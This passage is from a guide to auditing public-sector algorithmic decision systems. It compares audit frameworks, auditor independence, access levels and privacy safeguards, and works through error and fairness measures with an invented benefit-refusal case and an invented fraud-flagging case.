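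The auditor could easily have missed this by interviewing only the developers. The guide's task list includes interviews with the team but none with applicants. Elsewhere in the guide, though, Aránguiz Villagrán asks auditors to describe every affected group, including people who never use the system. Software that sets bus frequencies, for example, also changes the journeys of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Auditors should also interview families who were refused, since they may know of errors that never reached a caseworker.

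### Collecting the documents

The auditor next lists the documents that should exist and uses those documents to prepare two profiles. According to Aránguiz Villagrán, the data profile covers the data's origin, collection, structure, governance and quality. The model profile covers the model's design, development, use and monitoring, and who is accountable for it. Raji and colleagues use existing formats for much the same purpose, with datasheets for data and model cards for models. A full development history also helps, because an auditor who can compare versions may be able to find when a fault first appeared.

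These documents help the auditor decide where to look for problems. Raji and colleagues use the example of an imaginary smile detector in a photo booth. Their datasheet for a public collection of celebrity faces shows that 77.8% of the people are aged 45 or under, so an auditor would know to test the detector on older faces. In the city, the data profile shows that the developers trained the model on a household survey from the capital, which included hardly any farm workers. That makes the caseworker's observation more plausible, but it is not yet evidence that the refusals were wrong.

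Documents are often scattered across teams or missing. In some cases, Raji and colleagues let auditors write the missing documents themselves or require the product team to write them. An internal auditor may have the authority to require this, but an outside auditor depends on the contract or the law for it. A description that a developer writes from memory two years later is weaker evidence than one written at the time, and the auditor should note this. Well-organized documents can also mislead if they describe a version of the system that the agency no longer uses.

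### Testing and the risk matrix

The Algorithmic Audit Guide lists three tasks for the testing stage: reviewing the documents, simulating faults and searching for vulnerabilities, and preparing a risk matrix. Raji and colleagues call the practical part of this stage adversarial testing. Auditors write inputs that they expect to cause the failures on their list, then check whether those failures occur.

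In the city, the auditor invents two families of the same size at the same address, each with wages of 6,000 a year. One earns 500 every month. The other earns 2,000 a month during the three-month harvest and nothing for the rest of the year. Just after the harvest, the system counts recent wages of 1,500 for the first family and 6,000 for the second. It awards the benefit to the first and refuses the second, although the law treats them alike.

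The test shows the mechanism, but not how many real families it has affected. To estimate this, the auditor draws 300 of the 1,800 refusals at random and checks each family's payslips for the full year. The auditor finds that 45 of the refusals were wrong, including 24 of the 75 issued to seasonal workers' families and 21 of the other 225. The auditor also checks 200 of the awards and finds that 6 went to families above the income limit.

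The risk matrix brings these results together with the criticality rating. The guide does not lay out the matrix. In the version by Raji and colleagues, auditors estimate how likely each failure is from the tests and how severe it would be from the earlier stages, then combine the two into a high, middle or low rating. Probability and depth fit these two scales. Distribution has no place of its own, but an auditor can include it by giving each affected group a separate row. If errors in at least 20% of the cases checked count as a high probability and errors in under 5% as a low one, the city's matrix looks like this:

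| Failure | Probability | Depth | Distribution | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers in need are refused | High (24 of 75 refusals) | High: too little money for food | One group, with a quarter of all refusals | High |
| Other families in need are refused | Medium (21 of 225 refusals) | High: too little money for food | Spread across the city | High |
| Families above the limit are paid | Low (6 of 200 awards) | Low for families, some public cost | Spread across the city | Low |
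| Outsiders obtain families' data | Low (no success in tests) | High: exposure of income and address | All applicants | Medium |

If the auditor had put all wrong refusals in a single row, their rate would have been 15%, a medium probability, and the average would have hidden the 32% rate among seasonal workers. Scaled up to the whole pilot, the sample suggests that about 270 families were wrongly refused, including about 144 families of seasonal workers.

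The cut-off points are judgements, and the auditor should publish them with the matrix. Multiplying the ratings as numbers from 1 to 3 would be a mistake, because a rare disaster (1 × 3) would then score the same as a frequent nuisance (3 × 1). A matrix also can't include a failure that nobody thought of. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, citing critics who say that governance based only on risk failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis.

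### Analysing the results and following up

In the fifth stage, the auditor finalises the matrix, helps prepare a plan to reduce the risks, compiles a history of the system's development and writes the report. Raji and colleagues model this history on the design history file that makers of medical devices must keep. Later readers can use the history to work out who decided what, and when.

In a simple action plan for the city, the developers could convert the older wage records so that the system can use a full year of them, and the auditor could check the new version on a fresh sample of applications. Until then, a caseworker would review every refusal of a family with seasonal work. Raji and colleagues have auditors and engineers write such plans together, which makes the repairs more likely to be feasible. But an auditor who helped design a repair can't judge it independently, so another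 auditor should probably examine the new version.

A plan can also fail by repairing only the fault with the clearest cause. In the city, the 21 wrong refusals among other families have no known explanation. An opaque model makes it difficult to find the cause of such errors, and therefore to choose a repair, but an auditor can still count them. The city's auditor did so by comparing the system's decisions with payslips, which doesn't require understanding the model. Aránguiz Villagrán is therefore too pessimistic in conceding that, for systems whose inner workings are unknown ("black boxes"), a technical audit can only evaluate whether the developers took the necessary precautions.

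The Algorithmic Audit Guide describes the post-audit stage briefly but lists no tasks for it. The organisation decides whether to keep using the system or to modify part or all of it, then carries out its plan and monitors progress. To set priorities, it sorts the audit's answers into three classes: extreme urgency, extreme importance and recommended revision. This classification appears in an annex of guiding questions, which the English PDF does not include. An agency that uses the English version therefore has to write its own questions and decide what makes a fault extremely urgent. It would be sensible for the city to treat the wrongful refusals of families as extremely urgent, and to postpone the extension to the region until the new version has passed its check.

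### What changes when the system is already in use

Raji and colleagues describe five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Aránguiz Villagrán attributes six to them, counting post-audit as a separate stage. More importantly, Raji and colleagues designed their audit to end before launch, because external audits usually come after a system has hurt people and can often examine only its outputs. An internal team has access to the training data and intermediate models, and can recommend abandoning the project. In their examples, the company might launch a smile detector after retraining it on more varied faces, but stall or cancel a child abuse screening tool.

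The Algorithmic Audit Guide applies nearly the same tasks to systems in use, but some of them need to change. The auditor can now compare the predictions in the earlier social impact assessment with what happened. The auditor can also estimate the likelihood of failure differently. Raji and colleagues estimate it from how often adversarial tests cause a failure, but testers choose those inputs because they expect trouble, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary cases. Once a system is in use, an auditor can instead count failures in a random sample of real decisions. The guide's testing stage doesn't include this task, even though the guide places audits after deployment, so an agency that follows the list literally could test its benefit system without checking any of its actual refusals.

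The final decision also differs. A company that cancels a product before launch loses money and time. If the city switches its system off, payments to more than a thousand families may stop unless caseworkers can take over, so the auditor also needs to examine the alternative. The refused families have a claim to back payments, which a procedure that ends before launch does not need to cover. A system in use may also change during the audit. One assumption Aránguiz Villagrán lists is that the system behaves in use as it did when the auditor examined it. To make this assumption reasonable, the agency should record the version and either postpone updates until testing is over or tell the auditor about each one.

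Some of the advice carries over unchanged. Raji and colleagues describe auditing as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and argue that organisations are more likely to accept findings that come from a fixed and fair process. They cite surveys of tax auditing in several countries, which found that a fixed and vetted method helps to persuade companies to respect the results. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, which weakens their audits, and they see such audits as one part of a broader system of checks.

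### Should the verdict be pass or fail?

The binary verdicts that Aránguiz Villagrán prefers are useful because a finding of "non-compliant" is harder to explain away than a graded one. A minister can read "moderately satisfactory" as praise while an opposition politician reads it as a scandal, and neither has to act on it.

For many questions, however, nobody has set a threshold for passing. Birhane and colleagues note that audit standards range from vague principles to exact thresholds. The four-fifths rule for hiring tools is an exact one, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to parity a system must come, but have no answer. They note that safety engineers usually define a level below which a risk is tolerable, and suggest that similar standards could develop for ethical risks.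 In the guide, Aránguiz Villagrán cites an evaluation of 16,000 cases in which COMPAS was about 71% accurate and calls this far from ideal for criminal justice, but does not say what accuracy would be enough.

Even with a threshold, a sample may not show whether a system meets it. The city's criterion allows at most 10% wrong refusals in any group. For seasonal workers the sample gives 32%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 43%, so the system clearly fails. For other families it gives 9.3%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 13%, so the true rate could easily be above the limit. An auditor limited to "compliant" or "non-compliant" must either pass the system on weak evidence or fail it on a result below the threshold.

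Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions in design checklists because they encourage box-ticking. They would rather ask engineers to describe how they assess a risk. Someone who has run one superficial test can answer "yes" to "Did you test for bias?", but answering "How did you test for bias, on whom, and what did you find?" would show how limited the test was.

It is probably best to keep the binary verdict for individual criteria. The agency and the auditor should set each threshold during scoping. The report should also give the measured value and its uncertainty beside each verdict, and allow a third result, "not established", when the sample is too small or documents are missing. The other families' refusals would get this result, which the auditor could resolve by checking more cases. Grades are still useful for deciding what to repair first, and the guide uses them this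 way in its three classes of urgency. A single verdict on the whole system is less useful, because a system that fails one of twenty criteria may need a small correction or an immediate shutdown, depending on which one.

### How other guides divide the work

Aránguiz Villagrán, who thanks the consultancy Eticas for early discussions, places audits after deployment. Eticas writes on its web page *Auditing algorithms* that an audit can take place before, during or after a system's development. The page draws on the firm's 2021 *Guide to Algorithmic Auditing*. fAIr LAC's *Glosario inteligencia artificial* (2022) credits the same guide for a definition under which either the institution that designs and uses the algorithm or an outside specialist can do the audit.

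*Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) sets out a much more detailed procedure. The auditor starts with a model card and a system map, traces the points where bias can enter, and tests for it. For high-risk systems, the checklist recommends a further adversarial audit once they are in use. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published the checklist, but it represents the author's views and not necessarily the Board's.

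State auditors have their own guidance. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a white paper in November 2020, according to AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020). It contains a catalogue of audit topics chosen by risk, testing methods and an Excel tool. Readers need some knowledge of statistics but no expertise in machine learning. The five offices and Brazil's audit office have since produced a new catalogue, which the National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool* describes as a playbook for a system's whole life cycle.

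In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 tools that auditors use, interviewed 35 practitioners and sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit: discovering harms, identifying standards, obtaining information from the auditee, collecting it from outside, analysing performance, communicating the results and advocating change.

| Source | Intended for | When the audit takes place | Main addition to the six stages |
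|---|---|---|---|
| Eticas | Users of an algorithm, and people worried about someone else's | Before, during or after development | A search for bias throughout the life cycle |
| Galdon Clavell | Data protection inspectors and other auditors | When the system exists and has a real context | A map of where bias enters, and a public report |
| National Audit Office and partners | State auditors and public bodies | Across the life cycle, including live operation | Control of changes to the system |
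| Ojewale and colleagues | Internal and external auditors | After deployment | Finding harms at the start, and advocacy at the end |

The guides broadly agree on the core of an audit, which is to decide what to examine and against which standard, gather information, test the system and report. Most also look beyond the code to the organisation that uses it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the guides share sources and authors. Raji is also an author of the study by Ojewale and colleagues, and Birhane and colleagues, who describe audits in similar stages, took theirs from that team's taxonomy. The state auditors had a separate starting point. Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* says it is based on their experience with conventional software, pilot audits of machine learning and scientific findings. Their experience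 with machine learning was limited at first. When the National Audit Office introduced the paper in *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, it said it was not coming across many machine learning models in public decision-making.

Galdon Clavell's most useful addition is a chain of points at which bias can enter: the world, the data, the population, the sample, the variables, the patterns, the predictions and the decisions, which then change the world. An auditor following the chain looks for a cause of bias at each link. In the city, the sample is at fault because it came from the capital, and the variables are at fault because they use three months of wages to represent a year. The chain also covers caseworkers who trust the scores too much, because it continues past the predictions. But many of its accompanying questions can be answered with a yes or no, such as whether the organisation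 has verified that its training data had no previous biases, so an inspector should ask for the evidence behind every "yes".

Galdon Clavell and Aránguiz Villagrán also disagree about what an audit can question. Galdon Clavell's checklist describes a clear limitation of any audit: it starts from an existing system and so does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. Aránguiz Villagrán would let an auditor stop early because a system is unworkable, and treats abandoning it as a real option. Galdon Clavell's questions come close to this, since inspectors must find out whether the organisation compared the system with other options, including ones that use less sensitive data. The limitation seems to come from how people usually scope audits, and an agency can avoid it by including the alternatives in the scope.

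Unlike the six stages, the state auditors' new catalogue covers change control, the rules for approving, testing and recording updates. If the city's agency had kept such records, the auditor could have seen whether the developers ever used a full year of wages and, if so, who approved the change.

Ojewale and colleagues extend the process at both ends, from discovering harms to pressing for changes. The six stages begin once an agency has chosen a system and invited an auditor. Outside auditors often start earlier, by finding out that a system exists and whom it may be harming. They may also have to do without the auditee's documents, so collecting information from outside is a separate stage. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) covers methods for this, from scraping and fake accounts to ethnographic study. Ojewale and colleagues found many tools for evaluating systems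 but far fewer for discovering harms (45 of 390), communicating results or pressing for changes. Their search was in English and found mostly Western tools, so it may have missed some that auditors use in Latin America.

Few auditors seem to follow a complete procedure. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 practitioners in which 62% used existing tools, such as software for measuring fairness, but only 7% used a standard framework for the whole audit. Two audits of similar systems may therefore have examined different things, so an agency that wants to compare their conclusions has to read how each auditor reached them.

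## Who should carry out the audit, and what must they be allowed to see?

What an audit can find depends on who does it, who pays them and which records they can see. In the invented city, the auditor could count the wrongful refusals because the agency handed over its list of refused families and let the auditor check their payslips. A journalist would not have had that list. The agency's own staff would have had it, but their manager might not have wanted to know how many refusals were wrongful.

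### Types of auditor

There are four main types of auditor. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, which a contract or a law can change.

| Auditor | What they can see | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Data, model, earlier versions and staff | The auditee | The auditee |
| Hired external auditor | What the contract allows | Usually the auditee | Usually the auditee, through the contract |
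| Regulator or national audit office | What its legal powers cover | The public | The public body, within secrecy laws |
| Uninvited outsider, such as a journalist or researcher | Outputs, public records and the accounts of people affected | A newspaper, university or donor | The outsider |

Writers use the common labels "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" audit differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) applies them to internal teams, contractors, and people who have no contract with the auditee, respectively. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) also counts a firm that the auditee hires to do the audit as a third party. Aránguiz Villagrán's *Algorithmic Audit Guide* builds access into the definitions, so that a second-party auditor is a supplier, client or contractor who can get into the system's server, while a third-party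 auditor judges the system only by its results. A regulator with the power to inspect code fits neither definition. An agency that orders a "third-party audit" for the sake of independence could also end up with an audit limited to outputs. It is safer for the contract to state separately who the auditor is and what the auditor may see.

In principle, regulators and audit offices seem the best choice, since the auditee neither picks nor pays them and the law can force it to open its files, but they often lack capacity. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) notes that data protection authorities may have the power to audit algorithms but can lack the resources, and usually investigate in other ways. Some public bodies also fail to test for important problems. According to Raji, Xu and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested commercial face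 recognition for years without comparing demographic groups. Although NIST already had the access it needed, it made the comparison only after outsiders raised the issue in *Gender Shades*. It found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than White men to be misidentified.

### Independence and payment

Aránguiz Villagrán requires every auditor, internal or external, to have had no part in developing the system. But this rule does not cover financial ties, so a consultancy that has never seen the code satisfies it even if the supplier chose the consultancy, pays its fee and may buy other services from it next year.

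*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a scale of auditor independence that takes account of who pays. The lowest level is self-review, followed by review by a second team under the same management, and then by a separate organisation that the auditee pays. At the highest level, someone other than the auditee appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. In most external audits of algorithms today, the auditee pays.

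Research on older kinds of audit suggests that an auditor's independence matters a great deal. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. Car owners who can choose an inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Emissions testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits. In a study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. The evidence for rotating auditors is mixed, because a new auditor has to learn how the organisation works from scratch.

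None of these studies covered algorithms, where the problem is probably worse. An emissions test has a fixed limit and a standard instrument, so anyone can repeat it and expose a lenient inspector. An algorithmic auditor often chooses what to measure, which groups to compare and what period to cover, which leaves more room to please a client.

The main source of evidence about algorithmic auditors is the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues. They contacted 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit. The auditors ranked unwilling auditees and cost as their biggest obstacles. Several interviewees said that companies avoided audits because they believed that not knowing how far their models discriminated gave them some legal protection. Of the 43 auditors who answered a question about unmet needs,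 65% lacked a commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, 40% lacked access to the system's outputs or decisions, and 37% could not publish a report.

Internal auditors had the best access but less freedom to publish than independent auditors. None of them reported lacking data or technical access, but 58% of hired auditors and 50% of independent ones did. Half of the independent auditors said they always disclosed their results, while 30% of internal and hired auditors could disclose theirs no more than half the time. The survey included only 11 internal, 12 hired and 16 independent auditors, so one different answer would change a group's percentage by at least six points. It also reached only one auditor in South America, so it may not describe conditions in the region for which Aránguiz Villagrán wrote.

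Two audits of American hiring software, which both Costanza-Chock and colleagues and Raji, Xu and colleagues discuss, show how much depends on the terms under which auditors work. pymetrics, which screens job candidates, hired researchers who examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their method and results in full. But pymetrics had helped to frame the questions, and several of its employees were co-authors, so other researchers objected when the company advertised a "third-party audit". Its competitor HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, which interviewed people inside and outside the company and reviewed the documents for one of its assessments, but did not test the data or models. HireVue made readers of the report sign a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the findings. Both companies paid outsiders, but only the pymetrics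 audit gave readers enough information to judge the work for themselves.

Raji, Xu and colleagues propose that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit, and that an oversight board discipline auditors who break the rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers audits of leading AI companies, recommends fees that do not depend on the result, public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on the sale of other services.

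A public agency that commissions an audit of its supplier's software is also being audited, because its own staff chose the threshold and use the scores. If the system can cut off a family's income, it would be better for a finance ministry or audit office to choose and pay the auditor. An internal audit may be enough for a low-stakes system. Internal auditors are useful whatever the stakes, because they can check each new version before an outside auditor has signed a contract.

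### What the auditors need to know

An independent auditor who does not understand the system is of little use. Aránguiz Villagrán asks for three kinds of expertise in the team. The first is enough knowledge of the programming languages and methods behind the system to check how the developers chose and handled the data. The second is knowledge of the field in which the system operates. The third is a firm grasp of the relevant ethical principles, data protection and ways to prevent discrimination. In the city, a programmer could confirm that the software adds up three months of wages correctly, while a specialist in benefit law would see that it should add up twelve months.

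About three-quarters of the auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed assessed a system's accuracy or fairness, but only about half checked whether people had a way to report harm or appeal against a decision. A team of data scientists could easily miss that families who are refused never receive the appeal form.

Even specialists can judge the same evidence differently. Raji, Xu and colleagues report a study in which food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions differed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent. As a precaution, a second auditor could recheck a sample of the findings, such as 30 of the city's 300 refusals, which would add little work.

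### Records, contracts and data-sharing agreements

For an audit after deployment, the auditor needs the data profile, the model profile and the development history, and the auditee should also be able to produce two logs:

- **Decision log:** for each case, the date, the version, the facts as the system received them, the score and the outcome.
- **Override log:** each case in which a person departed from the system's output, with the reason.

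The Algorithmic Audit Guide covers the profiles and the history in some detail, but includes little about logs beyond a general principle that data, processes and decisions should be traceable. Once a system is in use, though, the logs may be the most valuable records. With a decision log, the city's auditor could tell whether a clerk had entered a family's wages wrongly or the model had given them too much weight. An override log would show how often caseworkers correct the system and, together with later outcomes, whether their corrections help. A system may also behave differently while auditors are testing it, which is a reason to check records of live decisions.

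The auditor must also be able to trust the logs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* proposes testing evidence by whether the auditee, its provider or its host could have altered it undetected. A supplier that runs the system on its own servers could probably alter the logs in this way. The agency can reduce this risk by keeping its own daily copy.

The best time to secure all this is before the agency signs the purchase contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. Aránguiz Villagrán recommends clauses to the following effect:

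- The agency may audit the system, with no limit on the number of audits or their conditions.
- It may do so itself or appoint someone else.
- The supplier gives access to the source code.
- The supplier delivers user manuals, policies and technical descriptions of how it designed, trained and implemented the system.

The supplier's internal compliance rules must never obstruct an audit, and the agency needs a staff member with enough technical knowledge to manage the contract. These terms are sensible, but they don't cover access to the logs, a working copy of the system for testing, or the right to publish the findings. HireVue's non-disclosure agreement shows why an agency should agree on publication terms in advance.

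A separate data-sharing agreement protects the people in the records. It sets out the responsibilities of the auditee and the auditor, the purpose of the transfer, what happens to the data at each stage and which security standards apply, and the auditor promises to use the data only for the audit. Aránguiz Villagrán also suggests anonymising the database if auditors receive the training data to repeat the training. Anonymised data would not work for every task, however. The city's auditor needed names and file numbers to match refused families with their payslips. The agreement could let the auditor keep these identifiers until the matching is complete and then require their deletion.

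### What each level of access allows an auditor to conclude

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's inner workings, including its parameters. "Outside-the-box" access covers the surrounding material, such as documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

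Black-box tests can prove that a fault exists. Two invented families with equal yearly wages were enough to show that the city's system treats seasonal workers differently. But such tests cannot rule out other faults, because there are too many possible inputs to try. A form with only 20 yes-or-no questions has more than a million possible sets of answers (2²⁰), so 10,000 tests would cover less than 1% of them. Casper and colleagues add that the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the outputs for those cases without repairing the model.

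*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. This access lets auditors gather evidence from the actual system instead of relying on a description of it, works for any kind of model, and allows auditors to test cases that have not arisen yet.

White-box access can settle some questions for every possible applicant at once, at least for simple models. In logistic regression, the odds s / (1 − s) equal e to the power of the weighted sum of the facts. If an address in a certain district has a weight of 0.7, it multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2, whatever else is on the form. A tester without the weights would see this effect only in the cases they tried, unless they already knew what type of model it was. The parameters of a large neural network are much harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues, who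 wrote mainly about such models, describe methods that use the parameters to search for inputs that cause failures, or to find out whether the model represents a particular concept. They accept that the methods for finding concepts are still imperfect.

Auditors can learn from documents why a system has a fault and what its developers knew about it. For example, an internal test report might show that the developers had noticed the problem with seasonal wages and released the system anyway. That information is directly relevant to accountability, and auditors could not get it from the system's outputs or parameters.

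| Access | What the auditor can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How the system treats the cases tested | Whether it fails in other cases, and why |
| White-box | How the model turns facts into a score (exactly, if the model is simple) | Whether the target and the data were good choices |
| Surrounding documents | Why the developers made their choices | Whether the system behaves as they describe |
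| Records of decisions and outcomes | How often decisions were wrong, and for whom | What caused the errors |

The last row is often the most important for decisions about people, although it is not a separate level in Casper and colleagues' scheme. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in a health care algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' illnesses, and they could not have found it from the algorithm's parameters. If an agency can give an auditor only one thing, it should probably be a random sample of real cases with their outcomes.

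### Auditing without the auditee's cooperation

Outside auditors can use only what they can observe or obtain legally. Eticas describes seven methods for such "adversarial" audits. Three of them, scraping, fake accounts and collecting data from volunteers who use a platform, mainly suit websites and apps. A welfare office, for example, has no page where an outsider can submit large numbers of invented applications. The other four are easier to use on systems like a welfare office's: reading code that is already public, having real people use the system under set conditions, comparing predictions with known outcomes, and interviewing the people affected.

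An audit needs real participants if a program cannot imitate them. The insurer Zurich Seguros has a virtual assistant that estimates age, smoking status and body mass index from a person's face and then quotes a price for life insurance. Eticas suspected that the assistant might treat people with Down syndrome unfairly. A pilot study with public photographs found that facial analysis software was less accurate for people with Down syndrome. Eticas then designed a test in which 20 people with Down syndrome and 20 similar people without it would use the assistant, but had not finished collecting the data when it published the guide in 2023.

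Eticas audited VioGén, a Spanish government system that estimates the risk to women who report gender violence and so determines their protection. Eticas asked the Interior Ministry for information and meetings, but the government did not act on the request. The auditors therefore used a public record of women killed by partners or former partners to compare VioGén's scores with what had happened. They also interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, whom they reached with help from a partner organisation, the Ana Bella Foundation. Eticas reported that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection received it, and that officers raised the system's score in just 5% of cases.

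These methods leave large gaps. A record of deaths can show what share of the victims had low scores, but not how many other women with the same scores remained safe, or how many high scores were unnecessary. Thirty-one interviews can uncover a problem without showing how common it is. The 5% figure may mean that officers trust the system too much, or that they seldom have grounds to raise a score. An auditor would need the override log and the case outcomes to tell which. Eticas itself expects an adversarial audit to find instances of bias and prompt developers, regulators and the public to ask about them, rather than to assess a whole system conclusively.

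Some outsiders audit a system by building a copy of it. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the French association La Quadrature du Net did this in 2023 to audit the family allowance fund's fraud detection model. It could not query the model or obtain labelled data, and it ran invented typical profiles through the copy. In simulations, Zaccour and colleagues found that such copies can give reliable results, but only if the outsiders know the type of model and its settings and have plenty of complete data. Otherwise the auditor may find faults that exist only in the copy, or miss faults in the original.

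Outsiders also face legal risks. Raji, Xu and colleagues report that researchers at New York University received a cease-and-desist order over their study of Facebook's advertising, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. A journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the law was the biggest barrier to this work, even though a federal court had ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination did not violate the US anti-hacking law.

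### Trade secrets

Companies often refuse access on the grounds that it would expose their intellectual property or help people game the system. Public bodies refuse too. Zaccour and colleagues mention that the Dutch government would not allow a technical audit of SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud. The worry about gaming is a fair reason not to publish a model's weights, since applicants could use them to adjust their answers, but it does little to justify withholding the weights from an auditor who has promised confidentiality.

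Other industries have found ways to give auditors access while protecting confidential information. Raji, Xu and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed gave auditors some access to such information. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard. Auditors can run analyses on a model through an interface that prevents them from copying its parameters. They can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and laws can penalise auditors who leak or exploit what they learn, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level a developer already accepts from its own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

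In 2021, while lobbying the European Union, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but Google has a point about error rates, since the city's auditor needed payslips rather than code to count wrongful refusals. An auditor needs code and documents to find out why the errors occurred. An agency could therefore reasonably begin with outcomes and demand the code if the error rate is too high, but its contract needs to include the right to that code from the start.

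Auditors' methods should not be confidential. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the audits that EU law requires of large online platforms, relied on public versions of the reports, without their confidential annexes. It could not verify that the auditors had carried out the procedures they described, and noted that non-disclosure agreements might prevent auditors from explaining those procedures in interviews.

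### Privacy

Privacy is a more serious objection than trade secrecy, because the records concern people who did not ask for an audit. A cautious agency may send a small sample, remove some fields or supply artificial records. Zaccour and colleagues tested how such precautions affect an audit's findings. They trained models on two US datasets, covering 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 residents of New York State. They measured racial disparities with complete audit data, then degraded the data and measured again.

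Small samples were often misleading. In one case, where the true difference between the groups was 7 percentage points, the wrong group appeared disadvantaged in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records and a quarter of samples of 500. Removing an important field could hide a large disparity if the auditors had to run the remaining data through the model themselves. Synthetic data, which imitate the statistical patterns of real records, did worst. They understated the disparity in every case where one existed, and data from one of the four generators showed equal treatment whether or not there was a disparity. An auditee could therefore appear cooperative by supplying plenty of synthetic data while concealing the disparity the auditor was looking for.

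Totals with added noise did much better. Under differential privacy, the agency adds a random amount to each count before releasing it, so the figures reveal very little about any one person. In the method Zaccour and colleagues used, the average size of this amount is 1/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, a count is off by two people on average, and at ε = 0.05 by twenty. The city's sample included 24 wrongful refusals among 75 seasonal workers' families, or 32%. An error of two in the 24 would change this to 29% or 35%, both still clearly above the 10% limit. An error of twenty could produce anything from 5% to 59%. In the simulations, an ε of about 0.5 was enough for reliable results with 1,000 records, and larger samples allowed stronger privacy.

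Noisy totals are therefore suitable for regular publication, but an auditor who has to find the cause of a disparity needs to see the real records, preferably in a secure room at the agency. Even totals can be useful in court. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only tables of past decisions by gender to examine the tax authority's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud. It could not query the model or see the facts behind any decision, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

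## How do auditors measure errors and unequal treatment?

Auditors who have records of decisions and their outcomes can count how often a system was wrong and compare its errors across groups. They can calculate several different rates from these counts, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

### Counting correct and wrong flags

Suppose a welfare agency uses a system that flags benefit claims for a fraud check. Last year 8,000 people from group A and 2,000 people from group B, a protected minority, made claims. Assume for now that someone later established whether each claim was fraudulent. The figures are invented.

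| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent and flagged (correct flags) | 240 | 60 |
| Honest but flagged (false positives) | 560 | 340 |
| Fraudulent but not flagged (false negatives) | 160 | 40 |
| Honest and not flagged | 7,040 | 1,560 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The simplest summary is accuracy, the share of all claims that the system classified correctly. Here it is 8,900 out of 10,000, or 89%. But only 500 of the claims were fraudulent, so a system that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate. Accuracy also treats a missed fraud and a wrongful suspicion as equally bad. Auditors get more information from rates that each cover only some of the claims:

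| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | False positives ÷ all honest claims | 560 / 7,600 = 7.4% | 340 / 1,900 = 17.9% |
| False negative rate | False negatives ÷ all fraudulent claims | 160 / 400 = 40% | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| Precision | Correct flags ÷ all flags | 240 / 800 = 30% | 60 / 400 = 15% |

An honest claimant in group B is more than twice as likely to face a fraud check as one in group A. Checks on flagged claims find fraud half as often in group B as in group A. But fraudulent claimants have a 40% chance of escaping detection in both groups, so an agency that reported only the false negative rate could truthfully say that its system treated the groups alike.

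The choice of denominator matters even when auditors aren't comparing groups. In the invented city, about 270 of the 1,800 refusals of food benefit, or 15%, were wrong. But if the audit sample is representative, about 1,434 families qualified for the benefit, so the system refused 19% of the families it should have helped. The first figure is useful to a caseworker deciding which refusals to review, and the second to a legislator checking whether the benefit reaches the people it is meant for.

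### One system, several verdicts

The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Under the US four-fifths rule of thumb, the ratio should be at least 0.80. In the fraud system, the favourable outcome is not being flagged, and the rate is 90% for group A and 80% for group B. The ratio is therefore 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89, which passes even though the system flags group B twice as often as group A.

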